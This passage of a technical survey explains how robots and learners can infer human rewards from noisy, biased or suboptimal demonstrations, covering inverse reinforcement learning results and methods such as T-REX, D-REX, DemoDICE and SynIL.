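Higher stakes can make up for a low β. If route B knocks over 24 glasses instead of one, the operator at β = 0.1 takes the better route 91.7 percent of the time, and each choice is as informative about w as a choice at β = 2.4 with one glass at stake. This works only for Boltzmann-style mistakes, because raising the stakes doesn't reduce slips in the noise-mixture model.

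### Biases that make behavior more informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested whether other departures from rationality can also help. The researchers simulated their demonstrators because they couldn't give a volunteer one particular bias or look up the volunteer's true reward to check the answer.

A rational planner can find the best policy by repeating the *Bellman update*, which sets the value of each state to the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value available from any action. Chan and colleagues created eight irrational planners by changing one part of this update at a time.

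| Change to the Bellman update | Resulting demonstrator |
|---|---|
| A Boltzmann average replaces the best action | Chooses noisily |
| Outcome probabilities become sharper or flatter | Overestimates or underestimates their control over events |
| Good outcomes look more or less likely than they are | Optimist or pessimist |
| Large rewards shrink and losses get a separate weight | Loss-averse |
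| The largest reward counts instead of the sum | Cares about the most intense moment |
| Future rewards get a heavier discount | Short-sighted |
| Planning stops after a fixed number of steps | Short-sighted, with a sharp cutoff |
| The discount is steep at first and then flattens | Impatient now, patient about the distant future |

The first test used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner knew which irrationality the demonstrator had and exactly how strong it was, and computed the probability of each possible reward from one recording. With recordings of 30 steps, every irrationality except loss aversion had at least one setting that let the learner identify the reward better than rational behavior did. A strongly optimistic demonstrator was the most informative. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

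Results were similar on a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards, and one layout shows why. The rational walker always goes around the hole toward the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 point or nothing. A walker who plans only five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward when it is worth a point and ignores it when it is not. The short-sighted walker earns less, but the learner can tell from its path whether the smaller reward is worth anything.

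In the third test, a driving simulation, a driver wanted to merge into the right lane, which held two slower cars, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever weight they put on speed. Those who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if that weight was high enough. The learner gained 0.70 units of information about the weight from the driver who planned three steps ahead, 0.56 at five steps and 0.004 at seven, where 1.39 would identify the weight with certainty.

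Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as large as possible. In their example, one action is worth θ points, where θ is a positive whole number, and the other is worth zero. The rational policy is the same for every θ, so it reveals nothing about θ. The Boltzmann policy is different for every θ, so anyone who knows the policy exactly can work out θ. But telling θ = 10 from θ = 11 using recordings would take a very long time, because at β = 1 the demonstrator makes a mistake only once in about 22,000 choices in the first case and once in about 60,000 in the second.

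One suggestion is to train people to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would be useful only if people could keep to the irrationality built into the robot's model of them.

### When the learner has the wrong model

In all of those tests, the learner had the correct model of how the demonstrator planned. Chan and colleagues then gave it a Boltzmann model with β = 10 for every demonstrator, including those with quite different biases. The loss from using this wrong model was far larger than the differences in loss between irrationalities. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its initial guess.

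In the ice grid, for example, a walker who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the nearer reward because the other one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes a noisily rational walker concludes that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. Longer recordings would only strengthen this mistake. Similarly, if an operator who wants the screwdriver mixes up the left and right keys and presses left five times, a learner with a Boltzmann model at β = 1 ends up with odds of 22,000 to 1 in favor of the mug.

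A learner that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength usually still did better than one that used the Boltzmann model. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as heavy discounting for a walker whose planning had a sharp cutoff.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate the model of the demonstrator has to be. They measured its error with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two policies give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. Their first result applies to any task with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever, and to any set of recordings. However small an error one allows, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by less than that in every state, but for whom the inferred reward has a squared error more than half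 the largest possible.

In the proof, this demonstrator is unusually likely to take exactly the recorded actions, but no more likely than the model to take actions right next to them. For example, it might be very likely to push a lever to 0.731 but not to 0.732. The two policies are almost identical overall but differ on exactly the data the learner sees. Hong and colleagues consider this too contrived to occur in practice.

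Their second result rules such cases out by assuming that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises must not become attractive again as it rises further. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

so a better model of the person guarantees a tighter bound on the error in the reward. The assumption is not automatic, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

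The constant c in this result depends on how random the demonstrations are. In the example with the two routes, the curvature of the log-probability is β²d²p(1 − p), the same expression as the information per choice. With w = d = 1, the factor 2/c is at least 800 at β = 0.1, about 4.6 at β = 2.4 and 440 at β = 10. If the operator takes the better route 2.5 percentage points less often than the model predicts, perhaps because the key for that route is slightly stiff, the learner's estimate of w, which should be 1, falls to 0.88 at β = 2.4 and to 0.37 at β = 10. At β = 0.1 it falls to zero, so the learner infers no preference between the routes. Recording millions of choices from a nearly random operator would reduce the statistical error but not this error.

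In simulations, Hong and colleagues found no sign of the catastrophic case. On three grids with lava, and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with small thrusters, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a behavior clone on these recordings to stand in for the human, then gave the learner a series of models that moved step by step from a near-optimal player toward the clone. The inferred reward improved as the models got closer to the clone. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each model in the series was a mixture containing more of the correct model than the one before, and the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. When researchers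 try to model a real person, their errors may not shrink so steadily.

### Three agents that behave alike

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner can't avoid the danger of assuming a wrong planner by inferring the planner and the reward together from behavior alone. Their proof gives the learner complete knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state, which is more than any real learner could have. Even then, the learner can't work out what the person wants.

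Suppose the gripper's operator always makes the same move from the same square. At least three agents would produce exactly these moves.

| Agent | How it chooses | Its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the operator's move, 0 for any other |
| Minimizer | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the operator's move, 0 for any other |
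| Indifferent | Makes the operator's move whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

A robot built to maximize the first reward would copy the operator. With the second, it would avoid everything the operator did, and with the third, it would have no reason to prefer any move. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same behavior. For example, an operator who wants the mug and is good at getting it would press the same keys as one who hates the mug and is equally good at defeating their own wishes.

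Every possible reward fits every possible policy, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward consistent with the recordings. Watching the operator in more environments shows how much the glass matters when the operator is known to be optimal, but it doesn't help here because all three agents can be extended to any new table.

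Scientists usually break such a tie by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behavior must contain the policy, because running the planner on the reward outputs it. The three agents in the table add only a few lines to the policy, so they are close to the shortest possible explanations. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

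They also argue that the true explanation is probably much longer than the three empty ones, because a realistic account of human biases needs a lot of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to specify how much more. This claim about length is a conjecture, but the argument does not depend on it entirely, since the proven part already shows that the empty explanations are among the simplest.

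People work out each other's wishes all the time, which seems to contradict the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what it is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. Optimality is one such assumption, but weaker ones are also compatible with the theorem.

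Evidence other than behavior may also help. In one example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand against Bob, who is playing very confidently. If she wants money, she may call his bet because her cards are good. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she may call because his confidence suggests that he will win. The action is the same in both cases, but an observer who could follow her reasoning might tell the two motives apart.

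### Learning the demonstrator's mistakes

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This alone does not avoid the impossibility result, because a person who minimized the negated reward on every task would behave identically. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward on some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

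Their planner was a neural network with a structure modeled on the Bellman update. When the rewards for some tasks were known, they trained the network to predict the demonstrator's policies from those rewards, then froze it and searched for rewards that would explain the policies on the other tasks. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's policies.

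The tests used mazes of 14 by 14 squares and six simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, one gave in to nearby temptations, and one took long detours to avoid them. Shah and colleagues tested each of the six with and without Boltzmann noise. The table averages their results within each group. A score of 100 percent means a robot planning with the inferred reward earned the maximum possible true reward.

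| How the learner got its planner | Six demonstrators without noise | The same six with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal, neural network | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed Boltzmann, neural network | 75% | 85% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Assumed near-optimal, exact calculation | 96% | 48% |

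Learning the planner was the safest choice when it was unknown whether the demonstrator was noisy. But the neural network planned imprecisely, which reduced performance more than the biases did. Without noise, a learner that assumed near-optimal behavior and calculated exactly scored 96 percent, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works in such cases because a biased demonstrator may still end up at the best square and stay there, so the learner can infer where to go. In these mazes, assuming optimality reduced performance mainly when the demonstrator was noisy.

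This looks milder than the losses Chan and colleagues found, partly because the two groups measured different things. Chan and colleagues measured the probability the learner gave to the true reward. In a maze, a reward can be wrong in most respects and still lead the robot to the right square.

The learner with no starting point illustrates the impossibility result. In mazes with the same rewards but new walls, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner, yet it had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. Low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a system has correctly inferred someone's intent.

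Reddy and colleagues make a narrower assumption that suits the operator with the backwards keys. They assume that the person tends to choose well, with some randomness, given their beliefs about what the controls do, and that these beliefs are the only unknown part of the planner. The learner starts with a correct model of the controls. It uses tasks with known goals to find the beliefs that make the recorded actions most likely, then uses those beliefs to interpret the person's actions on new tasks.

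One known task is not enough to infer what a person believes the controls do, because the learner could explain every action by supposing that the person expects every key to lead straight to the goal. A second task with a different goal makes that explanation much less plausible. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person's imagined controls are a scrambled version of the real ones, so that each key press stands for an intended one. This made the inferred beliefs more accurate when they were not too far from reality. The method can in principle work without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that the beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

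In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of such misguided demonstrators, but succeeded once it used the learned beliefs. Twelve people then played Lunar Lander. The physics that best explained their play ran more slowly than the real game, as if they expected more time to react. The system used this to work out where each player expected the lander to go next, and fired the thrusters that would take it there under the real physics. With this help, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. They also rated whether the game had carried out their intended actions on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.25 with the help and 2.75 without it. Nobody can check the inferred beliefs directly, but the help would probably not have worked if they had been badly wrong.

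### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

Different people make different mistakes, which gives the learner another way to separate intent from error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* presents IRLEED, a method that estimates the shared reward r along with each person's distortion ε and rationality parameter β. It starts from a guess and computes how each person would behave if the guess were right. If someone visits a certain kind of square more often than predicted, the method raises the value of such squares in both that person's distortion and the shared reward. The change is proportional to that person's β, so for the same mismatch, a demonstrator with β = 0.1 has a twentieth of the influence of one with β = 2.

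The method works without advance knowledge of who is skilled, but it does need people's distortions to differ. A person's behavior depends only on β and on the sum of the shared reward r and that person's distortion ε, so adding something to r and subtracting it from everyone's ε changes nothing in the data. The paper therefore proves that the true reward fits the recordings as well as any other, but not that it is the only one that does. If one operator stops a square too early and another a square too late, the errors can cancel out, but if a badly placed camera makes all of them stop early, stopping early looks like part of the goal.

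Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward, not a model of their mistakes. The learner discards every reward under which a demonstrator would have fallen short by more than their limit, and keeps the rest. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and if the limits are correct, the true reward always remains in the set.

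One theorem applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behavior. The surviving rewards are then nearly right, with an error no larger than the mixture's distance from optimal behavior plus its allowed shortfall. Another theorem requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's allowed shortfall is small enough to rule that reward out, but no demonstrator has to be near-optimal. People who are each good at one part of a task may meet this condition even if none of them can do the whole task.

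Kim and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, which carry a walker from one square to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and walked past the others. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward, so a perfect score is zero. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's score improved from 0.389 to 0.043, while the score of a standard method based on the Boltzmann model barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. A method that fits the pooled data gives high rewards to whatever people do most often, and with 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal. Taking the most common move would fail for the same reason.

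They also trained a reward model based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on demonstrations from up to five demonstrators, each of whom could use one of five arithmetic tools and got the others wrong. They then tested whether the model scored a fully correct answer higher than one with at most one wrong tool call. It did 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with five. The standard method averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

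The drawback is that someone has to supply the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up. Even correct limits allow some rewards that explain nothing, such as one that is the same everywhere. The method therefore picks, from the rewards that satisfy the limits, the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse, such as random behavior.

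Nearly random demonstrators are a hard case for this approach. The operator with η = 0.9, who tries to fetch a mug ten squares ahead in twenty presses, falls about ten points short of the best possible score. If the screwdriver lies ten squares behind the gripper, the same recordings, scored as attempts to fetch it, also fall about ten points short. Any limit loose enough to allow the true goal therefore also allows the wrong one. The comparison with random behavior could still favor the mug, because the operator drifts about two squares toward it on average, but the learner would then be relying on the same slight bias in the key presses that the vote uses.

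## Simulations with deliberately spoiled demonstrations

In a simulator, unlike with a human demonstrator, researchers can write down the true reward, hide it from the learner, and use it afterward to score the result. They can also spoil the demonstrations with an exact amount of noise, then repeat the experiment with more.

However, simulated demonstrators make unusually tidy mistakes. The program draws each injected slip independently, but human errors are rarely independent. An operator who overshoots the mug, for example, may overcorrect on the next press. Many other simulated demonstrators are reinforcement learning agents whose training the researchers stopped early. These agents are clumsy, but they don't get tired or misread a screen.

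None of the methods in this section asks the demonstrator to perform again. Several do let the learner practice in the simulator.

### Ranking poor attempts

People who can't do a task well can often tell which of two attempts went better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this ability in a method called T-REX, which starts from attempts ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. A neural network learns a reward for each state so that higher-ranked attempts get higher totals. A reinforcement learning program then practices the task using the learned reward as its score.

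To train the network, T-REX turns the totals into a probability that attempt j is better than attempt i:

P(j better than i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

R(i) is the sum of the learned rewards over attempt i. The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the network's predicted probability that attempt j, the one that really ranked higher, is better. If the network gives two attempts totals of −10 and −12, it predicts with 88 percent confidence that the first is better. The loss is 0.13 if the ranking agrees and 2.13 if it doesn't. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, applied to a choice between whole attempts instead of single moves.

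Twelve attempts give only 66 pairs, so T-REX mostly compares short excerpts. For most of the Atari games in the experiments, it used 6,000 pairs of excerpts, each 50 to 100 observations long. Some pairs are labeled incorrectly, because a good attempt can contain a bad stretch, but the extra comparisons compensate for these errors.

A ranking removes some of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A reward of zero everywhere can't explain why one attempt ranks above another, and reversing the sign of the reward reverses the predicted ranking. The learner still has to assume that people rank attempts by what they want, but this normative assumption is much weaker than optimality.

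The demonstrators were partly trained agents, and the rankings came from the games' true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221 against the best demonstration's 32, but in Hero it scored 0 against 13,235. With recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score, it beat the best human attempt in three of five games.

T-REX also tolerated wrong rankings in up to about 15 percent of pairs on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When paid online workers ranked videos of the Atari attempts, their majority judgments were right for 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. It also worked on most of the robot tasks when an agent's later attempts were simply ranked above its earlier ones.

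A high score doesn't prove that T-REX found the demonstrator's intent. In Q*bert, it scored 32,346 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. The published Atari scores are also the best of three training runs, judged by the true score, which someone training a real robot wouldn't have.

### Adding noise to get a ranking for free

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to rank the attempts. Their method, D-REX, first trains a behavior clone on unranked demonstrations. It then runs the clone many times, replacing its moves with random ones at a series of noise levels. Attempts with less added noise are ranked higher. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize that reward.

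The simulated robot tasks used a single demonstration and 20 noise levels, with five attempts at each level. The Atari games used ten demonstrations and five noise levels, with 20 attempts at each level. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the demonstration scored 188, the clone −116 and D-REX 973. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. These scores are also the best of three runs.

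D-REX assumes that whatever becomes rarer as noise increases is probably something the demonstrator wanted. This is reasonable for independent slips but misleading for systematic errors. If an operator always stops one square short of the mug, the clone will too, and added noise will make it stop there less often, so D-REX will infer that stopping short is the goal.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that, in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise rises. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, point out that D-REX also ignores how far apart two noise levels are, treating a comparison between 0.1 and 0.2 like one between 0.1 and 0.9. Their version accounts for the size of the gap, and they report better results than D-REX on robot and Atari tasks.

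### When the clone is already close to random

D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behavior. Brown and colleagues give a formula that shows what happens when they are only slightly better. Let q be the probability that the clone takes the right action, ε the added noise and |A| the number of actions. The noisy clone is then right with probability

q · (1 − ε) + ε / |A|

As ε goes from 0 to 1, this falls from q to 1/|A|, so the ranking depends entirely on the difference q − 1/|A|. If the clone exactly copies a gripper operator with noise level η, the difference is 0.75 · (1 − η). The table compares attempts of 20 presses when the object is straight ahead. The last column gives the chance that a clone without added noise makes more correct presses than one acting at random, counting ties as half.

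| Operator's noise level η | Right presses, no added noise | Right presses, fully random | Chance that the ranking is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 5 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 5.15 | 5 | 52% |

These are the easiest pairs to rank, but at η = 0.9, a clone without added noise beats one with ε = 0.25 only about 55 percent of the time. Almost half the pairs would therefore be ranked wrongly, whereas T-REX tolerated about 15 percent on Hopper.

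More practice can average out this noise, since attempts are easy to run in a simulator. The average difference between the extremes reaches two standard errors after about 15 pairs at η = 0.9 and about 1,300 pairs at η = 0.99.

But more practice can't correct a clone that favors the wrong keys. With far fewer recordings than the vote over key presses requires, the clone's preferences are mostly due to chance, and D-REX would build a reward from them.

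If the clone instead always takes its most probable move, as the noise formula for the Atari games assumes, it already picks the most common key press in each state. With enough data it is nearly perfect before D-REX adds any noise, but with too little it consistently picks wrong moves. In both cases, the information about what the operator wants comes from the original recordings, and D-REX can extend it to new states but can't add to it.

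### Random recordings that show how the world works

Purely random key presses show what each key does, but not what the operator wants. A ten-by-ten table with four keys has 400 combinations of square and key. If visits are spread evenly, covering them all takes about 2,600 random presses, or 44 minutes at one press a second. Voting on the intended moves at η = 0.9 takes about seven hours of presses.

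A learner can therefore combine a large, poor set of recordings with a small, good one. Suppose the good recordings all follow one row of squares to the mug. A clone trained only on these has no example to copy once it drifts off the row. A learner with both sets can work out from the random recordings which key leads back to the row, and from the good ones that it should return there.

DemoDICE is an offline method built on this idea. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) divides it into three stages. First, a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell the good set from the poor one, and its output becomes a substitute reward. A second network then estimates the long-term value of each state from that reward. Finally, the program clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that lead to valuable states. A random press that happens to return the gripper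 to the good row can get a high weight. The discriminator serves a similar purpose to the confidence scores of Wu and colleagues, but it needs only the two sets, not a label for each action.

*CEIL* (2023) gives the quantity that DemoDICE tries to maximize:

−KL(d ‖ d_good) − α · KL(d ‖ d_large)

Here d describes how often the learner takes each action in each state, and the other two distributions describe the good recordings and the large set in the same way. KL is the measure introduced in the previous section for how much two distributions differ. The second term keeps the learner close to behavior that the recordings cover, so it doesn't rely on guesses about untested actions.

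That caution hurts performance when the large set is random. Suppose that, for a single decision, the good operator presses forward 91 percent of the time and each other key 3 percent. If the large set is uniform, the best compromise policy presses forward only 65 percent of the time at α = 1, but 88 percent at α = 0.1. For this reason, *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) proposes a looser constraint when the extra data are highly suboptimal.

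*TRAIL* (2021) also uses suboptimal data to aim for near-optimal imitation. Poor data can help without showing the way back to a good route. Suppose the gripper's keyboard has 40 keys, ten for each direction. Random presses reveal which keys do the same thing, so the good recordings only have to show which of four directions to take. By the bound from Foster and colleagues, a learner choosing among all 40 keys would need about 2.6 times as many good recordings.

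### When the good set shrinks or gets contaminated

For a simple goal in a fixed place, one good recording may be enough, because it ends at the mug and the random recordings show how to get there from anywhere else. More complicated goals need more good recordings. If the operator also wants to avoid breaking glasses, a single recording that never passes near a glass doesn't show that preference. With no good recordings, the learner can work out how to reach every square on the table, but not which square the operator wants.

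The good set can also contain bad recordings. Suppose only a share ρ of it is truly good and the rest looks like the large set. If an action is g times as common in truly good recordings as in the large set, the discriminator sees a ratio of

ρ · g + (1 − ρ)

A pure set gives a ratio of 10 for an action with g = 10 and a ratio of 0 for an action that never appears in good recordings. At ρ = 0.227, the ratios are 3.04 and 0.77, still a clear difference. At ρ = 0.01, they are 1.09 and 0.99, so DemoDICE would weight good and bad actions almost equally.

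Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, used an automatic filter to pick a supposedly good set from a mixture of recordings, and varied how strict the filter was. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to sweep a block to a target. When 84 percent of the chosen data was truly good, behavior cloning on the chosen set succeeded 95 percent of the time and DemoDICE 81 percent. When only 23 percent was good, cloning fell to 53 percent and DemoDICE to 67 percent.

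The large set therefore improved results when the good set was badly contaminated and worsened them when the good set was nearly clean. Each result averages only three training runs, so small differences mean little. With a clean good set, the benefit also depended heavily on the task. Compared with plain cloning, DemoDICE raised success from 55 to 82 percent when the robot had to put a lid on a box, but lowered it from 34 to 4 percent when the robot had to push two blocks to two targets, which it could do in several ways.

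### Recordings that include the rewards

*Offline reinforcement learning* also learns from a fixed set of recordings, but each step comes with its reward. Unlike in imitation, the learner can therefore identify the goal without inferring the demonstrator's intent, even if the demonstrator had none. If an operator presses keys completely at random, the keypresses don't reveal whether the goal is the mug or the screwdriver, but recorded penalties that stop at the mug do.

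In *SynIL*, Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the same recordings. Their offline method was implicit Q-learning, which resembles behavior cloning but weights each action by exp(3 · advantage). The advantage is the estimated value of the action minus the value of the state. They got the cloning scores for the simulated robots by replacing the 3 with 0, which turns the method into plain cloning.

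The table includes a third method, SynIL, which creates its own rewards. Robot scores are on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is an expert agent. The last two rows give success rates on tasks that six people of varying skill demonstrated by remotely controlling a simulated arm.

| Recordings | Behavior cloning | Offline learning, recorded rewards | SynIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, moderate quality | 54.4 | 54.4 | 46.6 |
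| Hopper, low to moderate | 14.4 | 66.5 | 99.9 |
| Walker, low to moderate | 15.5 | 69.5 | 74.5 |
| Hopper, moderate to high | 51.4 | 2.2 | 80.9 |
| "Can" task, six people | 56.7% | 67.3% | 94.0% |
| "Square" task, six people | 24.0% | 16.7% | 49.3% |

Recorded rewards helped most when quality varied widely, because they showed which parts of the data to follow. Rewards didn't help at all when the Hopper recordings all had similar, moderate quality. Training with rewards can also go wrong. The score of 2.2 looks like a failed training run, and on the "Square" task, a single reward at the end of each successful attempt gave too little guidance.

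### Judging skill by coordination

SynIL bases its rewards on an observation from neuroscience that a skilled person's joints tend to move together in a few regular patterns, called synergies. The program cuts the recordings into short windows and uses principal component analysis to measure how much of the movement one pattern explains, then two patterns, and so on. The *synergy level* is the average of these shares. If four joints move in perfect coordination, one pattern explains all the movement and the level is 1. If they move independently and by equal amounts, the shares are 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, and the level is 0.625.

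Standing still would also look well coordinated, so the score includes a bonus for varied movement. A neural network then divides each window's score into rewards for single steps. These rewards had a correlation above 0.8 with the true rewards in seven of nine sets of simulated robot recordings. The correlations in the other two sets were 0.53 and 0.58.

The method doesn't need labeled recordings, but it does use outside information. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the size of the movement bonus by looking at the correlation with the true rewards. They also warn that a repeated failure can be well coordinated and a clever recovery can be badly coordinated.

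Coordination measures how well someone moves, not what they are trying to do, so an operator who smoothly fetches the screwdriver gets the same kind of score as one who smoothly fetches the mug. SynIL can infer the goal only if most of the skilled movements in the data serve that goal. This was true in these tests because everyone recorded in a given set was attempting the same task.

### Capable people with limited controls

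Sometimes the operator knows exactly what to do but is limited by the controls. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*. The resulting demonstrations reach the goal but are slow and jerky. Every recording has this flaw, so the error is systematic.

Their method ignores the recorded actions and learns how close each state is to the goal. A state k steps before the end of a demonstration gets a proximity of δ^k, where δ is slightly below 1. The robot then practices, and its reward for each move is the increase in proximity. At first the method has no reliable proximities for states that no demonstration visited. If the robot's path leaves familiar states and later returns to them, the method fills in proximities for the states in between. A shortcut that nobody demonstrated can then earn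 a good reward.

In a simulated maze, the robot succeeded every time, while behavior cloning succeeded 12 percent of the time. A real arm trained in simulation picked up an object in 12 seconds, while behavior cloning took 100 seconds. A successor to D-REX that also ranks attempts by how much noise was added failed to learn the simulated pushing task when the controls were limited, which makes sense because noise was not what spoiled those demonstrations.

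The method assumes that demonstrations end at the right place, rather than that every action in them is optimal. Nearly random demonstrators break this assumption because few of their demonstrations end at the goal.

### Good enough on every count

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the theory that people often aim only for an acceptable result. Its method is meant to produce behavior that the demonstrator would accept, without working out exactly what the demonstrator's standards are.

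The learner gets a list of costs, such as the number of moves and the number of broken glasses. It compares its own attempt with a demonstration on each cost k and adds up

max(0, α_k · (learner's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

The total, called the *subdominance*, is zero only if the learner beats the operator on every cost by at least 1/α_k. Suppose the operator made 14 moves and broke two glasses, and both values of α are 0.5. A learner that makes 10 moves and breaks nothing has a subdominance of zero. One that makes 10 moves and breaks three glasses has a subdominance of 1.5. Making fewer moves doesn't offset the extra broken glass, because the operator might care more about glass than speed.

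Shah and colleagues prove that zero subdominance guarantees acceptability if the demonstrator's standards depend on the listed costs and none of those costs counts in favor of an attempt. The learner therefore doesn't have to estimate the penalty for a glass, which was hard to identify from behavior. Demonstrations stop influencing the learner once it beats them by the margin, so it can ignore the worst ones without a model of the noise. The researchers report much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than with existing methods.

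The list of costs already contains much of the intent. Whoever includes the distance to the mug has told the learner what to fetch, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything left off the list, such as the glasses. A nearly random demonstrator also sets a very low standard, so beating one on every cost is weak evidence that the learner does the task well.

### Explaining what went wrong

A single score can show that an action was bad, but not why. Yang and colleagues instead attach a short text to each recorded action, describing the current stage of the task, whether the action was good and how to correct the movement. A small language model learns to predict this text from the state and action. The researchers then train a policy on a good set of demonstrations, adding a penalty when the policy's action makes the text for the demonstrated action less likely. The policy doesn't practice the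 task during training, and the language model isn't used afterwards.

On the two-block task, this raised the success rate of behavior cloning from 34 to 47 percent, and that of a stronger kind of policy, called a diffusion policy, from 84 to 88 percent. On the sweeping task with a contaminated good set, the success rate was 72 percent when only 23 percent of the data was truly good, compared with 53 percent for plain cloning.

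Hand-written rules, not people watching the robot, produce the texts from measurements such as the distance to an object and whether the gripper is closed. The accuracy of the rules seems to matter more than the use of language. On the lid task, the method succeeded 80 percent of the time with the correct texts and 56 percent with shuffled ones, close to the 55 percent of plain cloning. Replacing the texts with category labels that carried the same information gave 82 percent. Texts from OpenAI's o4-mini model gave 55 percent, and they matched the rules' advice on movement 19 percent of the time.

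### What each method uses instead of optimality

All of these methods can tolerate poor demonstrations because they get information from somewhere else. For each method, the table lists that information and whether the learner has to practice.

| Method | What replaces the optimality assumption | Practice during training? |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX | A mostly correct ranking of the attempts | Yes |
| D-REX | The assumptions that the clone is better than random and that noise makes it worse | Yes |
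| DemoDICE | A small set of recordings known to be good | No |
| *TRAIL* | Good demonstrations, with suboptimal data as a supplement | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | The true reward at each recorded step | No |
| SynIL | The assumption that skilled movement is coordinated, plus a setting tuned on true rewards | No |
| Learning from constrained demonstrators | Demonstrations that end at the right goal | Yes |
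| Focused satisficing | A list of costs that covers what the demonstrator cares about | Usually; an offline version exists |
| Language critiques | Hand-written rules that judge progress and actions, usually with a good set | No |

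## Scoring each action: a study of hasty and failed robot demonstrations

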